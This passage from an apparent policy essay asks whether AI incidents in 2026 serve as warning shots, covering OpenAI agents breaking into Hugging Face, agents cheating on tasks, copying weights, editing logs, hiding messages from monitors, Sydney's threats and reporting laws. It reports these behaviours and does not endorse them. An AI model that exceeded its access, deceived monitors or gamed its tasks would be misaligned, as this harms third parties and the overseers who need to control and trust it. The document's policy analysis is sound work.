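OpenAI acted faster than any government. It shut down the models involved, paused some training and changed its rules on alerts, and it tied all of these steps to the break-in. It also paused some work on Astra, a later model, but that step had a weaker connection to the break-in. The pause followed tests which indicated that Astra could reach a "critical" level of cyber ability. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put at that level, and company policy called for stronger safeguards before release, so the pause might have happened without the break-in. The pause was temporary, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's strongest public model.

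In November, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company as embedded assessors. They may publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR's investigators had this kind of access for six days after the break-in, and the new arrangement would make it more regular. OpenAI agrees on the scope of the work with each organization, so it keeps some control over what they examine.

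Nvidia launched a platform that monitors agents from outside and stops them when they exceed their permissions. Mawson presents this as a response to general concern about autonomous agents. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to make agents easier to trust, since it makes most of the chips for AI.

The public's reaction to the incidents is less clear. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. But a poll taken after July cannot by itself show that the July incidents changed anyone's mind, and people had other reasons to be uneasy. The Center for American Progress describes growing distrust of AI, expressed as anger about data centers, and mentions fears about jobs. Most people with these worries may never have heard of Hugging Face. In 2026 the visible pressure came mainly from senators, state officials, researchers and advocacy groups,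 whereas the 2023 commenter expected the public to demand action after a disaster.

### No treaty on training

The commenter predicted treaties against training larger models. The main measures compare with that prediction as follows.

| Measure | Force in early December 2026 | Limits training? | Result of the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Officially voluntary | No | No, ordered in June |
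| California subpoena | Binding, for information only | No | Largely |
| LASST lawsuit | Pending | No | Yes |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | Pending | Would block it | Unclear |
| Guidance from NIST, CISA and NSA | Voluntary | No | Probably in part |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | No | Drafted before, introduced after |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No | Grew out of a June draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Would pause it | Probably in part |
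| US–China incident channel | Political promise | No | Unclear |

No measure in the table is a binding limit on training. The two that would limit training are a bill that is far from passing and a lawsuit that asks a court to do something very unusual. The measures with the best prospects cover access, reporting and emergencies. They would help control agents like the ones in July but would not prevent anyone from building a more dangerous model.

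One new American rule does restrict training, but only for China. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, making it harder for Chinese companies to get the computing power they need. Such controls predate the incidents and are part of the race between the two countries. If anything, they make a treaty harder to reach, because China is unlikely to see restraint as a shared project while the United States limits only China's access to chips.

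The difference between the government's responses in June and July also counts against the prediction. In June, a report that researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards led to a binding federal order within days. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and no comparable order against OpenAI became public. OpenAI had already shut down the main models itself, so an order would have accomplished less. But the contrast suggests that the administration reacts more to the prospect of foreigners using a powerful model than to an American company losing control of one.

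It is too early to say that the prediction has failed. Less than five months have passed since OpenAI's admission, and even the Chernobyl treaties, which governments wrote unusually fast, took five months. The new Congress gives supporters of stricter rules a better chance in the House, but they would still need the Senate and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The president has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

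## How could a warning be missed, misread or made harmful?

Governments may still be working toward a stronger response to the incidents of 2026, but a warning can also fail permanently. People may get used to incidents, blame the wrong cause or fix only the fault they can see. They may decide that they must be the first to have a frightening technology. A very bad disaster could leave governments too damaged to respond. The first three have already happened with AI to some extent, while the evidence for the last two comes mostly from other kinds of shock.

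### Getting used to it

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot called Bing Chat to its search engine. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name, and sometimes threatened users. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, quoted it as saying "I will not harm you unless you harm me first" and thought the chatbot might be one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" uses of AI so far. The threat was funny because Sydney couldn't harm anyone. Early warnings from weak AIs will often seem funny too, because it is hard to take a threat seriously when the AI can't carry it out.

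Microsoft treated the behavior as a problem of long conversations. Its post *The new Bing & Edge* said that after 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or give answers that did not fit its "designed tone". The company limited users to five questions per session, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* Within weeks it had raised the limit to six and then to ten. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported that Bing had 100 million daily users by then, largely because of the chatbot.

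The limit was a reasonable fix for a chatbot, but once it was in place, few people had a reason to ask what a model with the same tendencies would do if it could act on them. Auto-GPT, which let a model take actions, came out about seven weeks after the new Bing.

Harmless failures can reassure people when they ought to do the opposite. Suppose someone expects an AI to misbehave badly once in ten years and thinks each failure has an even chance of becoming a disaster. That comes to 0.05 disasters a year. Then five failures happen in a single year, all of them harmless. By a standard rule for estimating a probability from a short record, the chance that the next failure is a disaster falls from 1/2 to

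(0 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 1/7.

But failures now seem to happen five times a year, and with a 1/7 chance that each becomes a disaster, the expected number of disasters rises to about 0.71 a year. At five failures a year, it would take almost twenty years of harmless failures to bring the estimate back down to 0.05. Someone who judges each incident separately will notice only that it did less damage than feared. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that stronger models will fail as harmlessly as weak ones did.

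Organizations also make this mistake when staff see a warning sign, nothing bad follows, and they come to treat the sign as normal. Sociologists call this normalization of deviance. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in the weeks before the break-in.

Alarm does not have to last, though, if it changes what some people believe before it fades. Seth Herd noticed two skeptics change their views after Sydney. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that such changes depend on what people already think, because the meaning of an event is not obvious from the event alone. One of them had long wondered whether a machine could learn language without being programmed with the rules of grammar. When ChatGPT showed that it could, this person left a job in another field and founded a campaign group within months. Millions of others saw the same program and just found it useful.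 On this view, people who are counting on a disaster to persuade the public may never see one, and if it does come, it will help only as much as they have prepared the public to understand it.

### Blaming the wrong thing

People were quick to blame AI for a run of computer failures in November 2026. On November 11, Microsoft's email and office tools stopped working for many users. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on November 16, and the NSA lost an internal network the next day. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

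*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that people online immediately suspected an "AI agent doomsday" was behind the outages. Others blamed the grounded flights on an AI tool that the FAA was introducing. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes that listed an AI takeover among the possible events of November 17. In a poll for Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, 46% of likely voters thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% were not sure. The poll did not report how many suspected AI.

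AI did play a part, though a less dramatic one. It had helped people find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organizations rushed to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that these fixes had caused the NSA's outage. Experts disagree about the other failures. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites some who attribute most of them to fixes for flaws that AI had found. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that they were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades. The FAA's explanation, that a flood of traffic had destabilized old equipment, fits her account better.

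The failures were also less unusual than they seemed. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports a poll in which two-thirds of Americans thought major outages had become more frequent. The tracking service Downdetector received nearly six million American reports in the week to November 16, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five would have been typical.

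False alarms make real ones easier to dismiss. President Trump's response to the outages was "It's life", and he was roughly right about most of them. An official who has correctly dismissed several scares about AI may dismiss the next one from habit. A real attack did hit an unclassified CIA system in the same period, and nobody has said publicly who was behind it. People who look only for attackers can also miss a danger that doesn't involve one. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, regards the absence of an attack as the frightening part.

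Rumors spread fastest while nobody explains what happened. Sabin (2026), in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*, reports that suspected bots wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. Bots write many of the other posts too, so this share is less alarming than it sounds. During an outage at the software company Workday, they wrote 34% of the conspiracy posts and 27% of the rest. Timing may have mattered more. Speculative posts about Microsoft's outage nearly tripled on the second day, after the outage had lasted more than 12 hours. In July, five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in and OpenAI's admission that the agents were its own.

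People can also make the opposite mistake of overlooking an AI that was responsible. For example, an AI that controls intensive-care equipment in many hospitals might conclude that some patients would suffer less if they were dead, and kill several thousand of them. Each hospital would first investigate its own deaths. One might blame a power cut and another a bad software update, while a patient's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

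Even when everyone agrees that an AI caused an incident, they may blame only the person or company closest to it. After the Hugging Face break-in, critics had good reason to blame OpenAI's management. But a government that only fined or replaced managers would not learn what led the agents to break in.

Provider records and independent investigators can correct many of these mistakes, as they did in July with mistakes about the agents' motives. A mistaken belief can also move politicians. Senator Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the November outages were unconnected, and the Democratic leader in the House wanted briefings. But a law based on a mistake is easy to attack once the mistake becomes known, and the people who demanded it will find it harder to persuade politicians to listen next time.

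### Fixing only what people can see

After an accident, people usually repair whatever failed, which is sensible but may leave a more general danger in place. For example, OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had turned into a message board, but that did not remove their habit of using one. Better isolation of tests would make such break-ins harder, and good passwords stopped the attack on the water utility in Monterrey, but neither measure makes an agent less inclined to cheat when it cannot finish a task.

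Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that AI companies do not understand their models well enough to find the underlying fault when one misbehaves. They contrast these companies unfavorably with NASA. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Engineers traced it to a probable cause, a silver-plated wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line. They also learned why it was so deadly: the cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials, and the crew could not open the hatch until they had released the pressure. NASA could correct each of these problems, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When a chatbot flatters users who are losing touch with reality, its developer retrains it until it does so less often, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside the model.

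This is fair about the inner workings of models but too strong about incidents as a whole. Wijk and colleagues could identify the agents' motive from the agents' written reasoning, and engineers can use such findings to design better tests. But the investigators could not explain why so many agents stopped at the same moment, and written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what a model is doing.

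Yudkowsky and Soares also claim more broadly that humanity makes poor use of shocks. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts feared that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. They worried most about gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. Nobody has settled whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small chance should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since few researchers do them and the benefits have been slight. As of August 2025, the work continued almost everywhere with few restrictions, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. If governments would not ban something so small and unprofitable, they will find it much harder to restrict AI.

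Their other example is the invasion of Iraq, whose government had little to do with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse.

The bad responses to COVID-19 and in the Iraq example are too few to establish a rule, and the Chernobyl treaties are a counterexample. COVID-19 is also a poor guide to what people do once they know the cause of a disaster. The Iraq example is more useful because it also suggests how a misdirected response could help. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a disaster caused by a much weaker AI to get their ban. That ban could be right for the larger danger even if it were the wrong remedy for the incident that prompted it.

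### Racing ahead

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Americans had some idea of how advanced Soviet science was, since the Soviets had already built a hydrogen bomb and had tested a long-range missile that August, but most had not taken this seriously. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". The public was frightened anyway, because a country that could put a satellite into orbit might be able to put up a larger one with nuclear warheads.

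Sputnik worked very well as a fire alarm, but the US government responded by spending money to move faster in the race. After the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush had proposed a National Science Foundation with an initial budget of $33.5 million, but it received only $3.5 million for its first full year. By 1959 its budget was three times what it had been before Sputnik. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act less than a year after the launch.

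An AI scare could have the same effect by showing what the technology can do. If a few Chinese drones with better software defeated a much larger force, American generals would probably ask for the same software before asking for a treaty. Alarming machines can also win public support. Ukraine's military credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%, and voters elsewhere may want the same protection for their own soldiers.

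Companies could also use a disaster as an argument for building more AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who makes a biological weapon with an AI's help. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so the companies must quickly build a better AI for defense. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they might add that a smarter AI would have recognized the trick. Both arguments could be true, but acting on either would still produce a more capable AI that might itself be dangerous.

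A scare is probably more likely to start a race if it reveals a rival's success, as Sputnik did, than if it reveals a failure at home. After the Three Mile Island accident, fewer Americans wanted new nuclear plants. The Hugging Face break-in was closer to Three Mile Island, because an American company had lost control of its own agents, yet some senators at the hearing still worried that China would not pause. An attack by agents that a rival government had sent on purpose would be much closer to Sputnik. More spending would not necessarily increase the danger, though, since some of the money could be used to monitor agents and train people to investigate them.

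### Too damaged to respond

If someone created a pandemic with an AI's help, it could be worse than COVID-19, and health agencies and legislatures would have little time to work on AI rules. AI companies might slow down much less than governments, because disease does not affect computers and most of their staff can work from home.

Suppose a government needs W months of normal work to put a law into effect, and a disaster leaves it with only a fraction c of its usual capacity for the first D months. If it has not finished by then, the law takes

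W + (1 − c) × D

months. If W and D are both 24 and c is 0.25, that is 42 months. At the lower rate of takeover risk based on Paul Christiano's estimates, the longer wait raises the chance of a takeover before the law takes effect from 19% to 31%. At the higher rate, it raises the chance from 37% to 55%. If the pandemic reduced the monthly risk as much as it reduced the government's capacity, for instance by closing chip factories, the two effects would cancel exactly. The danger therefore comes from the difference between how badly the disaster hurts governments and how badly it hurts AI companies.

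Investigators would also struggle to show that an AI had helped. Historians still do not know where the 1918 influenza began, and a virus designed with AI might look like a natural one. The provider might have a record of the conversations, but perhaps only if its safeguards had flagged them as dangerous. Safeguards that failed to block a conversation may also have failed to flag it. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts or use an open model. AI would probably help researchers develop vaccines as well, so many people might be grateful for AI after the pandemic.

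A government can be incapacitated without mass deaths. The NSA lost its internal network on November 17, and its director decides which AI models fall under the executive order of June 2026. There is no sign that the outage interfered with those decisions, but a deliberate attack might.

However, emergencies give governments powers and public support that they usually lack. In 2020 many closed schools and borders within weeks. A government with good evidence that a particular model had helped to cause a disaster could order the provider to withdraw it without waiting for a new law. A limit on training would require long negotiations with other countries, which would be harder to sustain.

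### What small incidents can do

A warning can be useful without producing a treaty. An accident gives engineers a real failure to study and reproduce, even if the public ignores it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that investigators examine every plane crash in such detail that fatal accidents now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. They use aviation to show what AI companies lack, but it also shows that people can make a technology much safer by learning from a long series of accidents, most of which changed only a few procedures.

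The incidents of 2026 have started to build this kind of expertise. Outside investigators have gained practice investigating a break-in by agents, and federal agencies have had to work out what a company should do about a rogue agent. The people involved will know more when the next incident happens, and some will know whom to call, though none of this would stop a superintelligence.

Even weak measures add up. If each of five incidents leads to measures that remove 10% of the remaining risk, about 59% (0.9⁵) of the risk is left. If people lose interest, so that each response is only half as strong as the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), about 82% is left. But AI becomes more capable between incidents, and if this increases the risk by more than about 11% each time, the risk will grow despite steady cuts of 10%.

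Gradual learning also needs survivable failures to learn from. An AI that waited until it could win would provide none.

### Telling habituation from learning

News coverage is a poor guide to whether a warning has worked, because it fades whether or not anyone acts. Few people read reports on plane crashes, yet aviation keeps getting safer. What companies and governments do after the coverage stops is a better guide.

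| What to watch | Habituation | Gradual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first sign to shutdown | Stays the same or grows | Shrinks for incidents of similar severity |
| Causes of new incidents | The same faults return | Old faults stop, and new ones appear |
| Safeguards after publicity fades | Companies quietly relax them | Companies keep or improve them |
| Incidents that companies disclose | Only those too big to hide | Near misses as well |
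| Events that officials said would make them act | Officials ask for something worse | Officials act |

The number of reported incidents would not show whether people are learning from warnings or getting used to them, since it rises both when agents misbehave more and when companies report more honestly. Relaxing a safeguard can be ambiguous too. Microsoft's decision to allow longer chats with its chatbot Sydney could reflect learning if the company had already corrected the chatbot's behavior, or habituation if Sydney would still have threatened people in those chats.

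OpenAI's record since July is mixed. Its new rule on pausing after severe alerts suggests it has learned, if staff still follow the rule when they are busy and nobody is asking about July. But while OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about a day after the July alert, it waited at least ten days after discovering the Australian breach in August before telling the government. That breach was much less serious, which may explain some of the delay, but OpenAI should have been quicker if it had learned from July.

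## What can be done before a disaster happens?

Before an AI disaster, governments can draft laws, put an agency in charge and practise shutdowns, so that less work remains when the public demands action. They can also make companies report small incidents. But under the reporting rules of 2026, the public would probably not hear about an incident that stayed inside a company.

### Drafting before the window opens

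People who want AI rules will find it easier to ask politicians to prevent a repeat of an incident than to act on a forecast. But an incident can also start a race or lead to a law against the wrong thing, so it helps to decide what to ask for in advance, while nobody is panicking. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to respond badly to most warnings, but even they write in *Will there be warning shots?* that clear warnings would help much more if preparation began now.

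In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for governments to negotiate "off-the-shelf" treaties now, before a crisis. They think that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements nearly impossible in normal times, but that a crisis could briefly change this. As a precedent, they cite a US-led draft for phasing down the refrigerants called HFCs, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016.

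Drafting legislation before a disaster could save a lot of time. If ordinary legislation takes 24 months and open models match a new cyber ability after 6.5 months, people are unprotected for 17.5 months. Suppose drafting and hearings take 12 of the 24 months, and writing the detailed rules takes another six. A government with a finished draft would cut the unprotected period to 5.5 months. If it had also prepared the detailed rules, they would take effect about two weeks before open models caught up.

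A treaty limiting training would be harder to prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues would leave the hardest enforcement questions until governments need the treaty. But they also say China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights, and a limit on training would probably require some kind of inspection.

People may also prepare for the wrong disaster. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, fits the July break-in badly. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht compares this problem to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940. If the first AI shock involved deepfakes or job losses, politicians would consult media experts and unions, and their positions might harden before any incident involving agents. Leicht recommends forming alliances with such groups beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest writing treaties in separate modules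 that governments can combine to suit the crisis.

### An authority that has practised

In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked computers around the world, including many in Britain's health service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical reputation let it coordinate the national response. No international body had a comparable role, and WannaCry led to little international regulation.

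Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes such as Britain's AISI to have formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. Governments would define emergency powers in advance, such as the power to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a system, and courts would supervise their use. A law defining these powers would have been a better basis than export rules for the June order against Fable 5.

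China's government also wants to be ready for emergencies. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for "early risk warning and emergency response" (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*). The two governments may therefore find it easier to plan together for emergencies than to agree on limits to training.

Companies can practise too, by having an outsider pick a model at random, tell staff to stop every copy, time them, and then search for copies they missed. The exercise could reveal oversights like OpenAI's in July, when it overlooked a version of its main model. Officials could join in and practise confirming who was responsible and explaining it to the public.

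### If this, then that

A trigger is an agreement to take a specific step if people observe a specific event. Agreeing in advance makes it harder for officials to decide, after the event, that only something worse would justify action. The examples below are invented.

| If this is observed | Then this is done |
|---|---|
| An agent gets around a limit on its internet access or communication | The developer pauses the task until staff can explain how |
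| An agent enters a computer whose owner has not agreed to it | The developer pauses all work on that model within an hour and tells the authority within a day |
| An agent copies a model's weights out of secure storage | The model stays off until outside investigators have accounted for every copy |
| A second serious incident has the same cause as an earlier one | The developer trains no stronger model until the authority approves the repair |

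The first trigger would have stopped OpenAI's test on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, because staff knew by then that agents had found a route to other parts of the network. The last trigger would limit training, as the 2023 commenter hoped, but only at one company at a time.

Some AI companies have themselves promised to pause if they approached certain red lines. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned these promises. A company can drop its own promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive, so triggers need to be in law or under an outside authority's control.

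Triggers also give companies a reason not to look for problems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes this point about risk assessments. If a duty begins only when an assessment finds something, the company benefits from assessing less carefully. A law with triggers would therefore also have to require a minimum level of monitoring.

### What companies must report

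California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The model need not be on sale. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or injury.
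- Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

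The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports for the companies that have signed it, including OpenAI.

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
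| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's removal of its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25, two weeks after the break-in happened.

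### An incident that stays inside

Suppose an AI company has an agent, running on one of its own unreleased models, do routine programming. The agent copies the model's weights from secure storage to another of the company's computers and edits a log to hide this. Three weeks later, staff find the copy and delete it. Nobody is hurt, and no other company is affected.

The first three kinds of incident in California's law do not apply, because there was no injury or large loss. Editing the log probably counts as deception, and it happened outside a test. The company would have to decide whether the event showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to meet when they applied the law to the Hugging Face break-in. They object that the law makes reporting depend on a judgment of risk that often nobody can make until officials have a report.

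If the company did report, it could do so as late as 36 days after the agent copied the weights. The report would be exempt from California's public records law, and according to CalMatters (2025), even the version for legislators may omit what the company calls trade secrets. The emergency office must also send the legislature an anonymized summary every year. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That summary might show that a company had an incident of this kind, but not which company.

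The European code is stricter, since it treats a model's transfer of its own weights from secure storage as a breach even if nobody is hurt. The company would have five days to report the breach, if the duty covers unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the duty begins only once a model is on the market. But the EU AI Act's *Recital 115*, one of the passages that explain the act's purpose, refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. Any report would go to officials, and the code does not require anyone to publish it.

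The public would therefore probably learn of the incident only if the company, an employee or a journalist revealed it. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the threshold is again 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Outside evaluators, who may be the only other people to see such an incident, have no protection from retaliation.

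### How the rules worked in 2026

On August 10, a California official told a hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the state's AI law either. Later that month, METR published evidence of disguised commands. The official's answer looks less certain because that evidence bears on deception, though OpenAI denies that the tampering affected its monitors' logs.

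Europe's incident-reporting rules have had mixed results. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the break-in but that companies may not have to report future incidents. OpenAI did report that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, where they exchanged about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers had discovered the takeover, and the European Commission would not say when OpenAI filed its report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, and that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

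The EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. If it does, the Commission could use the power it has had since August to fine each company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its AI safety law by requiring monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past a third party's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but perhaps not the copying of weights, which involved no third party. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require short reports of unexpected behavior, dangerous abilities and security failures,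 even when they do no harm.

Officials can learn a great deal from confidential reports, but these reports can't work as a fire alarm because the public never hears of them. Immediate publication could make companies less candid or reveal a weakness that attackers can still use. A reasonable compromise is a confidential report at first, then a public one that names the company once the weakness is fixed. Leicht warns that near misses rarely make headlines, so the main readers of the public reports would probably be researchers and legislators' staff.

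### Demonstrations

A demonstration could provide some of the evidence that a disaster would, without harming anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI risk gives this some support. The skeptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. They said they would raise this to 1% if independent testers found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25% after a series of disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. The smaller increase may be because they, like the worried participants, expected people to react to such disasters. People also don't always predict well what would change their minds.

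Politicians may need a different kind of demonstration than technical experts do. An expert who sees a model copy its own weights can imagine what a stronger model would do next, while an official may conclude that something odd happened and the company fixed it. Some AI safety researchers expect officials to react more to a new weapon, an attack on infrastructure or a sudden military advantage. The June order against Fable 5 fits this expectation, since it followed what was in effect a demonstration by Amazon's researchers. But that demonstration concerned hacking, and officials might respond differently to a model pursuing its own goals.

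Skeptics can also say that a demonstration was staged, as Gregory Kurtzer did when Anthropic's worm spread between simulated devices. One remedy is to ask skeptics beforehand what result would persuade them and what they would then support. Another is to let a model that tries to escape continue in a simulated outside world, so that people can see what it would have done. This is difficult because models increasingly recognize simulations.

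The form of the evidence may matter as well. In experiments on climate change that Rachit Dubey helped to run, people felt more urgency when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a temperature curve. Being told that an agent escaped may likewise persuade more people than seeing a rising success rate, though the lake result may not carry over to AI. A better test would be to show a demonstration to a random half of a group of legislators and compare how the two halves vote a year later.

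### Is it wrong to count on a disaster?

People can expect some good to come from a disaster and still try to prevent it, just as a transplant surgeon who knows that some patients will live because of fatal motorcycle accidents can still want every rider to wear a helmet. Wilkinson and colleagues state that they do not consider crises desirable, and the 2023 commenter said much the same.

Expecting a small disaster to serve as an alarm could itself make people act less responsibly. A company might relax its safeguards because it expects early accidents to be small and instructive. A campaigner might hold back a bill that would pass more easily after a scare, and a researcher might exaggerate an ambiguous result. The people hurt in such an accident never agreed to serve as a lesson for everyone else. A useful check is whether someone would act the same way if they were certain that no alarm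 would ever come, because if they wouldn't, they are risking other people's safety.

### The case for waiting

The best argument against acting early is that early rules are often wrong. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": acting quickly may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024, he similarly argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that much stronger rules should depend on stronger evidence of imminent danger, with enough detail to write the rules well.

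SB 53 is evidence for this argument. Legislators listed the incidents that mattered before any major one had happened, and according to the state, the list did not cover the first one that did. Supporters of SB 1047 draw the opposite conclusion, because that bill would have required outside audits and a kill switch. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the break-in.

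Whether to wait depends largely on how much an early rule interferes with a later one. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that an alarm leads to a good response, which would remove 60% of the risk. Waiting then removes 20% on average. A weak early rule that removes 10%, followed by the same chance of a good response, removes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28,

or 28%. Waiting is better only if the early rule reduces the expected benefit of the later response from 20% to less than about 11%, for instance by convincing politicians that they have already dealt with the problem. These figures are invented and leave out what the rule costs, which could be high for a limit on training but is low for a duty to report.

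*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation for now while governments build the capacity to regulate well later. Reporting duties, monitoring and shutdown exercises fit that advice. Anyone who wants to wait for evidence has a particular reason to support reporting duties, because companies hold much of that evidence.

Lawmakers can also make an early rule easier to correct. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to annually review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, starting by January 1, 2027. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the part that failed in July.
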